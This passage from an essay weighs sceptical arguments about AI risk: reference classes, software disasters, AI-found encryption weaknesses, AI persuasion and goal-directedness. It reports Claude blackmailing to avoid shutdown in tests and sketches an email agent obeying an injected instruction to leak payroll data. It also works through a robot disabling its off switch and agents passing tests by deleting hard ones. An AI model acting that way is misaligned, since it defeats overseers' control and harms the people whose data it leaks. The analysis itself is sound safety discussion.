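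When a predicted disaster does not happen, it is often hard to tell whether the warning was false or the precautions worked. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored the year as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Very little went wrong when the date changed. The repairs must have prevented some failures, but some countries that did much less also had little trouble, so the alarm may have been partly justified and partly exaggerated.

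Only cases in which people ignored a warning and nothing bad happened support the track-record argument. A list of feared technologies that turned out fine also includes cases in which people heeded the warning, and those support taking precautions.

### The reference class problem

Even with a complete and fair list, someone would still have to decide which cases to count. A reference class is the group of past cases used to estimate the odds for a new one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the idea with car insurance in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer might estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of everyone in the same city, or only of people of the same age with the same type of car. The two estimates would differ, but perhaps by only 20% or so, which is good enough for an insurer.

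The choice of reference class matters more for unusual events. Narayanan and Kapoor take an example from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. In 2015, people wondered whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could still treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think this method fails completely for extinction from AI. They argue that none of the proposed reference classes, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, helps predict whether people will build superhuman AI or lose control of it.

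Narayanan and Kapoor criticise people who put a number on the chance of doom, but their objection applies equally to anyone who says that AI is probably safe because earlier technologies were. If past cases are too unlike AI to show that it is dangerous, they cannot show that it is safe either.

People who make the track-record argument take "technology" as the class, which includes spoons, penicillin and nerve gas. The word covers nearly everything that people make by using knowledge of how the world works, whatever those things do, so sharing the label is not enough to meet Hesse's causal condition. Lists of technologies that turned out well also tend to leave out nerve gas, because people think of it as a weapon.

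Still, the broad class has some merit, because it contains many cases and nobody can be accused of choosing it to get a frightening answer. Someone who compares AI to an invading species has already assumed much of what is in dispute. Most new technologies have also done more good than harm, and it is reasonable to expect the same of the next one until there is strong evidence against it. In the exchange *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a defender of estimates from historical trends complains that the other side calls them arbitrary but offers no other basis for an estimate.

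*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) concludes that the risk of AI is essentially like the risk of any powerful technology. Eden was defending people who worry about AI against critics who had called them luddites, although the conclusion sounds like the comparison with microwaves. Powerful technologies include nuclear weapons, so putting AI among them offers little reassurance.

This table uses invented counts to illustrate how much the estimate depends on the choice. "Serious harm" means many deaths or lasting damage on a large scale. The estimate uses Laplace's rule of succession, (k + 1) / (n + 2), where k is the number of harmful cases and n is the number of all cases. The rule prevents an estimate of exactly 0% or 100% when there are few cases.

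| Reference class | Cases (n) | Serious harm (k) | Estimated chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All feared technologies | 98 | 4 | 5 / 100 = 5% |
| Technologies hazardous enough to regulate | 28 | 8 | 9 / 30 = 30% |
| Arrivals of a more capable competitor | 8 | 5 | 6 / 10 = 60% |

AI could belong to all three classes, so the estimate ranges from 5% to 60% depending on which one is used. Averaging them doesn't remove the problem, because the result depends on the weights. Weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, in the order of the table, give 15.5%, while weights of 20%, 30% and 50% give 40%. The counts don't determine which weights are right. To defend a choice, a person has to explain what AI has in common with the cases in a class, which requires discussing how AI works.

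In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried this exercise with many classes. His starting estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. Most of the classes did not support a probability of catastrophe above 50%. Read this way, the historical record is evidence against near-certainty of catastrophe. But the highest estimate is more than a thousand times the lowest, and a 4% chance that everyone dies would be alarming.

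### What a track record can settle

A track record can supply a prior, which is an estimate made before looking at the particular case. Suppose someone accepts the invented 5% from the table, which is odds of 1 to 19, and then learns something about AI that is ten times as likely to be true if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. The odds become 10 to 19, or a chance of about 34%. If the new information is only twice as likely, the chance rises to just under 10%. Someone with a low prior therefore shouldn't be much alarmed by weak evidence, but the low prior doesn't justify refusing to look at the evidence.

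The record of false alarms can also shift the burden of proof, so that people who predict disaster owe others an account of how it would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments in particular must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people subject to them, and that a guess expressed as a percentage is no justification. That seems right, but waiting for proof is also risky. Orben cites the technology scholar David Collingridge, who observed that by the time a technology's bad effects are obvious, society has often grown so dependent on it that controlling it is slow and expensive. She also thinks that precautionary bans can sacrifice real benefits. Collingridge advised favouring technologies that are flexible and easy to correct.

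The record of false alarms cannot replace an account of the steps by which AI would or would not cause harm. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. They propose that analysts work out possible catastrophes in detail before anyone assigns probabilities to them. Speculation of this kind can also go wrong, as it did with brain fever, but it produces claims that someone can check against what AI systems can do.

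Ng seems to have seen this. He ended his letter by saying he felt a responsibility to keep an open mind and was talking to people who might be able to explain how AI could lead to extinction.

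## Whether a system that only processes data can be dangerous

Ng wanted someone to explain how AI could lead to extinction. Some sceptics doubt that anyone could explain how it would cause even one death, because all an AI model does is process data. The statistician William Briggs, in *AI Is Driving Many Crazy*, responds to a report that the AI model Claude had shown in tests that it would blackmail and kill to avoid a shutdown. "How could a computer model kill somebody?" he asks. He wonders whether it would flash the screen until someone had a seizure, or email the victim's address to hitmen. He finds blackmail slightly more believable, but says that programmers would only need to insert some code to prevent it. (A trained model has no hand-written rule about blackmail for them to change.)

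Other people say that AI is just mathematics and that multiplying numbers has never hurt anyone. Andreessen calls AI mathematics and code. In a second post, which lists reasons not to fear AI, Briggs describes a computer as a collection of switches that differs from an abacus only in degree.

Both versions assume, as the data argument does, that an AI model only processes data and that processing data harms no one by itself. Briggs accepts that bad people can use computer models for evil, but on this view the harm comes from the people.

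### Switches and brain cells

We can learn very little about what an AI model can do from the fact that it only turns inputs into outputs. A computer chip contains billions of circuits called gates. One kind, the NAND gate, takes two signals, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 only if both are 1. Engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates alone, so a pocket calculator, an autopilot and the computer that runs an AI model could all be made of the same part. Someone who knows that a machine only switches signals still can't tell which of these it is.

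The same event can have several true descriptions. When a computer wins at chess, voltages change on a chip, a program compares numbers, and White gives up a bishop to force checkmate. The description in terms of voltages leaves out the checkmate, but the checkmate still happens. Similarly, a nerve cell receives signals and passes them on, and nobody could find a plan for a burglary in any one cell, but people still plan burglaries. It is true that a brain passes signals, but saying that it "only" passes signals is misleading if this means that it can't do anything more interesting.

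A description of a machine's parts sometimes settles what the machine can do. A tape recorder plays back whatever is on the tape, so it cannot answer a question unless someone has recorded the answer. A similar argument about AI would have to show from the arithmetic that a model cannot do a particular thing, such as find a flaw in a bank's software. Pointing out that the model multiplies numbers is not enough, because what it can do depends on which numbers it multiplies, and training changes those.

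Briggs would reject the comparison with brains, because he thinks minds differ in kind from computers. He argues that some human thought is not material, and that a computer's output has only the meaning people give it. He points out that a computer taking one step a day would go through the same states as one taking billions of steps a second, and concludes that we shouldn't call the fast computer alive, since nobody would say that of the slow one. He quotes the philosopher John Searle, who held that a physical process counts as computation only if someone interprets it that way.

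Even if all of this is right, it shows only that AI models are not alive and understand nothing, not that they are harmless. The slow computer and the fast one may be equally lifeless, but a car will crash if the computer controlling its brakes takes one step a day. A voltage that opens a valve will open it whatever anyone takes the voltage to mean. Someone who argues that AI is safe because brains differ in kind from machines therefore has to name an ability that a machine would need to do harm, and show that only a brain can have it. Whether computation can amount to wanting something is a separate question. A columnist for TechCentral.ie, who is skeptical of both predictions of doom and conscious machines, thinks that the danger to take seriously "isn't conscious AI so much as competent one."

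Briggs writes that computer models can only copy and follow pre-set rules, that they cannot produce new ideas, and that mathematicians' jobs are in no danger. But in November 2026 Anthropic published new results about the mathematics of encryption that it had found using its AI models, and leading cryptographers considered them important enough to assess. Even if the models only recombined old ideas, that was enough to discover something experts did not know.

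### Three programs that did harm

The claim that processing data is harmless by itself is easier to test, because programs were harming people long before modern AI.

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with either a weak electron beam or X-rays, which it made by firing a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died as a result. In two of the cases, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator had selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the setting to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming error could make it miss a change made during that time. It then fired the strong beam with no target in the way. The first of the two patients should have received 180 rads but, by later estimates, received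 16,500 to 25,000.

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital began using new software, which a technician had installed on only seven of its eight servers. The software reused a signal that had once switched on an old trading function, and the eighth server still had that function. The function kept sending orders to the stock market because an earlier change had disconnected the code that counted completed trades. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which caused the same fault there. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

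Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in June 2010, was a program built to do damage. Most experts believe the United States and Israel made it, though neither has officially admitted this. The program looked for the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges at Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. The plant had no internet connection, so Stuxnet probably arrived on a USB stick. It ran the centrifuge motors too fast and then far too slowly, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

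These programs only processed data, but they did harm because their output controlled a radiation beam, orders to the market or motors. A brain also injures people only through the body it controls, so it is no defence of the data argument that the beam injured the patients and the program by itself did not, as a defender might answer. If "by itself" means that nothing and nobody receives the output, the argument shows only that an isolated AI model is harmless. People have no reason to keep a model isolated in that way, because it would be useless.

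### Limiting the connections

The best reply is that these are ordinary software risks, and engineers know how to reduce them by limiting what a program is connected to. The Therac-20, for example, had the same programming error as the later Therac-25, but it also had independent safety circuits, so the error blew fuses instead of injuring patients. The makers of the Therac-25 left those circuits out and relied on software. At Knight, a limit on the total value of outgoing orders could have stopped the losses within minutes. The regulator found that the firm had no adequate controls at the point where orders left for the market.

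Briggs adds that people have had computer models "hooked to everything for years." Internet services, airlines and the SWIFT payment network have all had failures, and life went on. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks that every computer failure will lead to collapse. But in an outage a computer stops working, and people can often wait until it starts again. Knight's servers kept working, and that was the problem. (Whether people could always unplug a system like that depends on the tool argument.)

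Limiting a system's connections works when the danger has to pass through a connection that engineers control. Stuxnet got into Natanz even though the site had no internet connection, because people carried it in. Some results of computation are also dangerous as soon as anyone knows them.

### The encryption warnings of late 2026

The encryption that protects banking and private messages relies on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. One widely used system, RSA, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a larger number. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 takes a moment with pencil and paper, but finding 89 and 97 from 8,633 takes longer. RSA-2048, a common version, uses a number with 617 digits. Anyone who found its two factors could read messages meant for the key's owner and forge their digital signature.

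An AI model that found a fast way to break into computer systems could be dangerous without a robot or even an internet connection, because it could print the method on paper. Somebody would still have to use the method, so this would be misuse, but the systems it would work on are already in place all over the world.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos had improved the best known attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, in 60 hours, effectively halving the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK had already survived two years of expert review. Anthropic also reported an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. Metz points out in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that nobody was using HAWK or the weakened AES to protect real data.

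At the end of November, people on social media claimed that an AI company had broken RSA-2048. Elon Musk said he had heard this from a few people, but no company had claimed to have done it. The Straits Times's *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that an Anthropic engineer used Claude in September to help break an 896-bit RSA number. This took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. Breaking a 2048-bit number would take tens of billions of times as much work, by the usual formula for the best published method.

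Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had found a way for a quantum computer to attack some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new encryption standards that the US government adopted to resist quantum computers. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer capable of such an attack. The independent Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that, against the standards as people use them, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The result does show that longer keys would add less protection against quantum computers than experts had thought. Anthropic said this lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of mathematics the two standards use. A cryptocurrency executive quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) thought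 the company had scared people for no reason. He was right about the papers as far as present-day security goes.

A more serious warning came two days later. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* summarises a joint statement in which three US government bodies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The bodies did not name the systems, and they saw no immediate and widespread threat. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that on the same day one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". Both descriptions can be true, because replacing encryption takes years and spies are already storing data they hope to decrypt later.

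On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in their own statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the new government standards and were unrelated to the papers of 30 November. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

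Nobody has published the details, so outsiders cannot judge how bad these weaknesses are. The head of the security company Cloudflare, who said AI companies had briefed him, told people to assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other main system in use. Gongora's *Digital security* describes a practical break of this kind as unconfirmed. The companies sell AI and may gain from looking powerful, but the government bodies that assessed the discoveries with them also took the discoveries seriously. There is good evidence that AI models have helped to find real weaknesses, but no public evidence that anyone can yet use those weaknesses to read a stranger's messages.

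AI can also strengthen encryption. Metz reports that Google researchers used it to prove mathematically that the protocol behind the messaging app Signal is secure. The companies found these weaknesses by looking for them and warned the government before the public, as careful developers should. The result may be safer encryption, but that depends on who finds a weakness first and what they do with it. The data argument was supposed to show that nobody needed to worry about such things.

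### When the output goes to a person

Briggs jokes about an AI model "spitting out nasty messages on a terminal nobody has to view." But people do choose to read what chatbots write, and they sometimes act on it. A model that states a wrong dose can harm a patient, for example, if a nurse acts on it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how much text alone can change what people think and do. In their first experiment, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, they moved people's ratings by 8.3 points,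 and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still did better, by 4.1 points. Its advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as a human. Without these limits it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 with them. The total number of claims predicted how far people changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did. People were hardly any more likely to think a persuader had lied when more of the claims were false.

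In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers who had worked for a firm that collected for the charity raised 6.6p more per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised 21.3p more.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants were also volunteers in paid online studies who talked to a stranger for 10 to 15 minutes, which is more attention than most people would give a political chatbot. The study therefore does not show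 that AI can convince any person of any claim. The models also tried to persuade people because the researchers told them to, not on their own initiative.

One common safety measure limits an AI model's connections by having a person read its output and decide what to do with it. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues makes this measure look weaker, because they raise the possibility that a system with the wrong objectives could persuade the people checking it. They did not test this, and a trained checker who knows the risk might be much harder to persuade than a survey participant. But a human checker differs from a fuse because the output being checked can change the checker's mind.

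### Broad skills and useful permissions

The Therac-25's program could only operate a radiation machine. Its engineers failed to foresee one dangerous sequence of keystrokes, but they had fairly few things to worry about, such as the strength of the beam and the position of the target. A single AI model can write software, give medical advice, argue about politics and look for weaknesses in encryption. Limiting what its output can do means considering all of these uses and combinations of them. Building Stuxnet, for example, required knowledge of Windows computers, industrial controllers and centrifuges, and a model with all that knowledge could help people who have none of it.

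Briggs says that a model could not do harmful things unless its programmers had allowed it to. This is often true of permissions, but people grant them because they are useful. Suppose an office gives an AI agent access to its email to summarise messages. This saves time, so the office lets it send replies too, and later lets it open files to make the replies more helpful. Each step is reasonable, but now a stranger can email the office a hidden instruction to find the payroll file and send it to an outside address. If the agent follows the instruction, it leaks everyone's bank details using only the permissions it was given to answer email. The office could prevent this by having the agent ask before it sends anything, but then someone would have to read every reply, which is work the office wanted the agent to take over.

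## Whether a machine that wants nothing can pursue a goal

The office agent that leaks everyone's bank details bears the staff no ill will. People who compare AI to ordinary machines can accept this case because a thief causes the leak. They find it much harder to believe that an AI system would act against people without anyone telling it to, since they think a machine, like Andreessen's toaster, wants nothing.

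"Wanting" can mean having an intrinsic goal or a functional one. An intrinsic goal matters to the system itself, as staying alive matters to an animal. A functional goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not the system feels or cares about anything. A hungry cat stalking a bird has both. A robot lawnmower that drives back to its charger when its battery runs low has only the functional goal of recharging. It will go round a flowerpot to reach the charger, but nobody thinks it cares whether its battery runs out.

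The word "want" shifts between these two meanings in the no-wants argument. The premise that only living things want anything is plausible if wanting means having an intrinsic goal, but a system with only a functional goal might still act against people. If wanting means having a functional goal, the premise is false, because the lawnmower wants to recharge. A defender of the argument has to show that a system without intrinsic goals could not act against people in the way they fear.

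### The case that machines want nothing

John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know", published in The New York Review of Books in 2014, reviews *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that machines far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. Searle had argued since 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. Someone who knows no Chinese could answer Chinese questions by following a rulebook for the symbols, and would still understand none of them. In the review he allows that a computer without consciousness can fly aircraft and win at chess, and that a person could program robots to kill everyone they see. But he denies that computers could set out to destroy us for reasons of their own, because "the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations." He thinks malice would be a threat only if it were real, and that real malice requires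 consciousness. MIRI, a research institute that worries about advanced AI, quotes the passage in its reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015).

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reaches a similar conclusion without relying on consciousness. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he describes a computer as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a device that follows simple instructions. Such a machine can behave in ways nobody can predict. He cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can tell from a program's code whether its output will have a given nontrivial property. Fortnow warns against treating our failure to understand a program as evidence that it has desires. If AI seems to pursue goals, he writes, that is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency."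 He worries more about people misusing AI or trusting it too much.

One of his readers asked whether brains do anything except compute. If they don't, then computation can produce creatures that at least seem to want things. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo offered an answer in Quanta Magazine, based on his enactive approach, in which caring begins with how living things keep themselves in existence. A cell makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It has to let food in without falling apart, so some things are good for it and others are bad. Di Paolo thinks a machine would care about its survival only if its parts depended on one another and on the outside world in this precarious way. He imagines a robot whose skills fade when it doesn't use them but which overheats when it does, so it might ask to put off a job until the next day.

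Today's AI models are not like that, because a model that gives a wrong answer does not begin to fall apart. Training changes a model's numbers in response to its outputs, but a separate program makes the changes, and the model does nothing to keep itself going. Di Paolo's account is better than just saying that machines are not alive, because it explains why being alive should matter. It is also reassuring because a machine that cared about itself would be less useful, so companies have little reason to build one. Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it might refuse to go to Mars because of the risk.

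The philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes the goals people assign to AI from the goals evolution gave to animals. Replying to a reader on his blog, he accepts that AI agents pursue more complex goals over longer periods than before, and that this brings new risks. But he says these goals give the system no stake in its own continued existence, whereas an animal's goals carry over from one situation to another and come with a drive to survive and to resist interference.

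A critic might reply that AI is now evolving too. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will favour AI systems that preserve themselves and gain power. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that some kinds survive and multiply more than others, and that offspring resemble their parents. Competing AI systems could meet these conditions. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, answer that animal breeding meets them too, yet breeders can choose docile animals. The more people with foresight decide which systems to copy, the less the process resembles the blind selection that made wild animals selfish. But Boudry and Friederich think that if AI systems went feral, reproducing without human supervision, the systems could be a grave danger and would resist anyone who tried to switch them off.

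### Missiles and chess programs

If all of these writers are right, AI has no intrinsic goals. A heat-seeking missile has none either, but it can follow an aircraft that swerves, because its sensor finds the direction of the heat and its fins turn it that way. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, borrows the example from the mathematician Olle Häggström to show that a machine can hit a target without feelings. A defender of the comparison can fairly object that somebody chose the target and fired the missile, so a person is responsible for any harm it does.

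Chess programs are a better example because they develop some preferences that nobody programmed. Häggström's *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* describes a program that plays many fast games against itself and adjusts how it values positions according to which valuations lead to wins. It may come to value having both rooks on the c-file (a column of the board) when the pawns stand in a certain way, and it will then tend to move its rooks there.

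If Searle is right, the chess program has no real desire. Häggström calls what it has a "z-desire", with the z standing for zombie, and points out that the program's opponent loses just the same. Searle had admitted that a computer might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a computer could form a z-desire to wipe out humanity, make z-plans for doing it, and kill people just as a conscious machine could. Häggström's argument shows that a lack of consciousness would not prevent this, but it does not show that any machine will form such a desire, since everything his chess program learns to value is on the board.

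The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something," and he is right that intelligence does not supply its own goals. But people routinely give AI agents goals, because an agent with nothing to achieve is no use to them. In a passage that MIRI quotes, Russell says his concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He gives a mathematical reason why such decisions could be harmful. When a system controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values if that helps the objective at all. For example, an AI system that runs a factory and is scored only on output and cost may let the river fill with waste, without any ill will, because clean water adds nothing to its score.

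The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that talk of AI wanting to survive rests on an illusion, but she told Quanta Magazine that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it were only playing a role.

### Comparing goals with rules

People have long disputed whether simple machines have goals. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in 1979 that even a thermostat has beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. Many philosophers found this absurd. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), some authors count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others insist that they only behave as if they were agents. Researchers who work on "as-if" agency study the behaviour without settling which side is right.

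This approach comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He said we take the intentional stance when we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and the physical stance when we predict it from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The physical stance works better for a thrown stone, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and a desire to reach the ground does not. For a program that plays the board game Go, the intentional stance works better. Its behaviour comes from a huge list of numbers, and a reader can learn almost nothing from them, but we can predict a good deal by assuming that the program wants to win.

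Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system that receives inputs x and produces outputs y. If it is a device, some rule connects its outputs directly to its inputs. If it is an agent, its outputs serve some goal. Before seeing any behaviour they give the two explanations equal odds, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = G / (G + D)

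where

G = Σ w(u) × P(y | x, goal u), added up over all the goals considered

D = Σ w(d) × P(y | x, rule d), added up over all the rules considered

P(y | x, goal u) is the probability that something pursuing goal u, with occasional mistakes, would produce the outputs the observer saw. P(y | x, rule d) is the corresponding probability for something following rule d. The weights w measure how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. One choice of weight is 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the goal's or rule's description, so each extra bit halves the weight.

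The calculation is easier to follow if it includes only the best rule and the best goal for each system. Each rule or goal has a score in bits, and a lower score is better. The score is the length of the description plus a penalty for predicting badly, which is −log₂ of the probability the rule or goal gave to the observed behaviour. The probability that the system is an agent is then 1 / (1 + 2^(score of goal − score of rule)). The figures in this table are invented.

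| System | Best rule | Cost of rule | Best goal | Cost of goal | P(agent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microwave timer | Run for the time set, then stop | 20 + 0 = 20 | Get the food hot | 20 + 20 = 40 | About 1 in a million |
| Thermostat | Heat when the room is below the set temperature | 20 + 0 = 20 | Keep the room at the set temperature | 20 + 0 = 20 | 1/2 |
| Coding agent | Edit whichever file the error message names | 60 + 200 = 260 | Get the program to pass its tests | 40 + 100 = 140 | Almost 1 |

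The timer's penalty comes from ten occasions when it stopped while the food was still cold or kept running after the food was hot. If each has a probability of 1 in 4 under the goal, all ten together have a probability of (1/4)^10, or 2^(−20), which is a penalty of 20 bits. The rule predicts all ten exactly.

A thermostat can be described by its rule or by its goal, and the two descriptions are equally short and predict the same behaviour. Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance.

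The coding agent takes 50 actions to repair a program. It reads the error, changes a function, runs the tests again, installs a missing library and gives up on a fix that doesn't work. Several moves would make sense at each step, so predictions based on the goal give the actual move a probability of 1 in 4 on average, and encoding all 50 actions takes 100 bits. With the rule, the probability is 1 in 16 and the total is 200 bits. A rule consisting of all the numbers in the AI model and the code that runs them would predict the agent's actions very well, but writing it out would take billions of bits.

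An observer could also say that the timer's goal is to run for exactly the time set. This fits the timer's behavior perfectly but only restates its rule, and anyone could do the same for any machine. The goal of passing the tests is informative because it explains many different actions in different situations.

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of the device explanation. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 in favour of the agent explanation. The method also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so a system does not have to pursue its goal perfectly to count as an agent. Random movement was rated 92% likely to come from a device.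 These are toy cases, as Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. The method is unlikely to give a precise probability for a real coding agent.

Whether a machine counts as pursuing a goal also depends on the observer. "Get the program to pass its tests" is a short description of a machine's behaviour only to someone who already knows how people repair programs. Searle would take this as support for his position, since he holds that even computation depends on someone's interpretation. He may be right about computation, but a pilot is still wise to assume that a heat-seeking missile will steer towards the engines.

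### What the measures leave open

Another method gives a degree instead of a choice between agent and device. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese lies on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its score is

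0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because that is just as unlikely to happen by accident.

The score depends on which outcomes the researchers think to measure. A system that steers towards something else may score low and still be strongly goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that nearly any system looks perfectly goal-directed if the outcome measured is its own output. Scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore reveal little.

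The measure also covers only the situations in which researchers observe the system. In the coding example, "get the program to pass its tests" and "get the program to work" may explain all 50 actions equally well. The two goals can lead to different actions when the tests are faulty, or when the agent could pass them by deleting the difficult ones. A high score for goal-directedness doesn't show which goal the agent has, which is the same problem as with the car that learned to stop at junctions instead of at stop signs.

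Some researchers doubt that goal-directedness is an objective fact about a system. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse going for a piece of cheese is after that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. They also imagine two mice racing for the same cheese, where each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. They conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

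These doubts weaken any claim to have found an AI model's true goal. They give little support to the no-wants argument, because if goals depend on how an observer describes a system, it is not an objective fact that machines have none. None of these methods tests whether a system cares about anything.

### Why a robot might protect its off switch

Getting a program to pass its tests is a harmless goal, and most of the goals that people give AI are like that. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals nevertheless give reasons for the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence*. Russell's version, which Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes, is about a robot that someone sends for coffee: "You can't fetch coffee if you're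 dead." The argument has four premises:

1. An AI system has a functional goal, and it chooses actions by how much it expects them to help achieve that goal.
2. For most goals, staying switched on, keeping the same goal and having more resources make success more likely.
3. The system can work this out and is able to act on it.
4. Nothing else in its goals or its design outweighs the advantage.
5. Therefore the system will tend to protect itself and gather resources, even when people would rather it didn't.

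Suppose the robot gets 1 point if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves its off switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it disables the switch first, it loses 0.02 points for the delay but is certain to deliver the coffee, so its expected score is 0.98. A robot that picks the action with the higher expected score disables the switch. If its designers take away another 0.5 points for touching the switch, the expected score for disabling it falls to 0.48, and the robot leaves it alone.

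Di Paolo's approach suggests the objection that survival cannot be a subgoal, because a creature that truly cared would put its own existence before other people's errands. But the coffee robot can disable the switch without caring. His point does show that the robot differs from an animal, which still wants to live after it finishes a task. The robot has no reason to mind being switched off once it has delivered the coffee.

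### Where the argument might fail

Quanta Magazine put the argument to Mitchell, who replied that people do not behave like this. If she asks someone for a cup of coffee, they don't try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. She is right that intelligence alone does not produce such behaviour. But a person who fetches coffee also wants to keep their friends, stay out of prison and get home for dinner, and these wants outweigh any small increase in the chance of getting the coffee. The argument's premise that nothing else outweighs the advantage is therefore false for people, and whether it is false for an AI system depends on what that system learned in training.

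Mitchell also cites the writer Ted Chiang, who says that the thing that really does pursue a single goal at any cost is a large corporation. This partly supports the other side. A corporation is not alive and has no feelings, and Chiang still expects it to do whatever it takes to stop people from turning it off. (It is made of people who do want things, however, so the likeness to a machine is imperfect.)

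Boudry's neater counterexample is a chess engine, which pursues only victory but does nothing to stop someone from switching it off just before it delivers checkmate. This shows that pursuing a goal with great skill is not enough to produce self-protection. The engine doesn't meet the premise that a system can work out the advantage of staying on and act on it, because its calculations include only the pieces on the board and it can only move them. A coding agent could meet that premise if it can read messages about its own replacement and run commands on the computer that hosts it.

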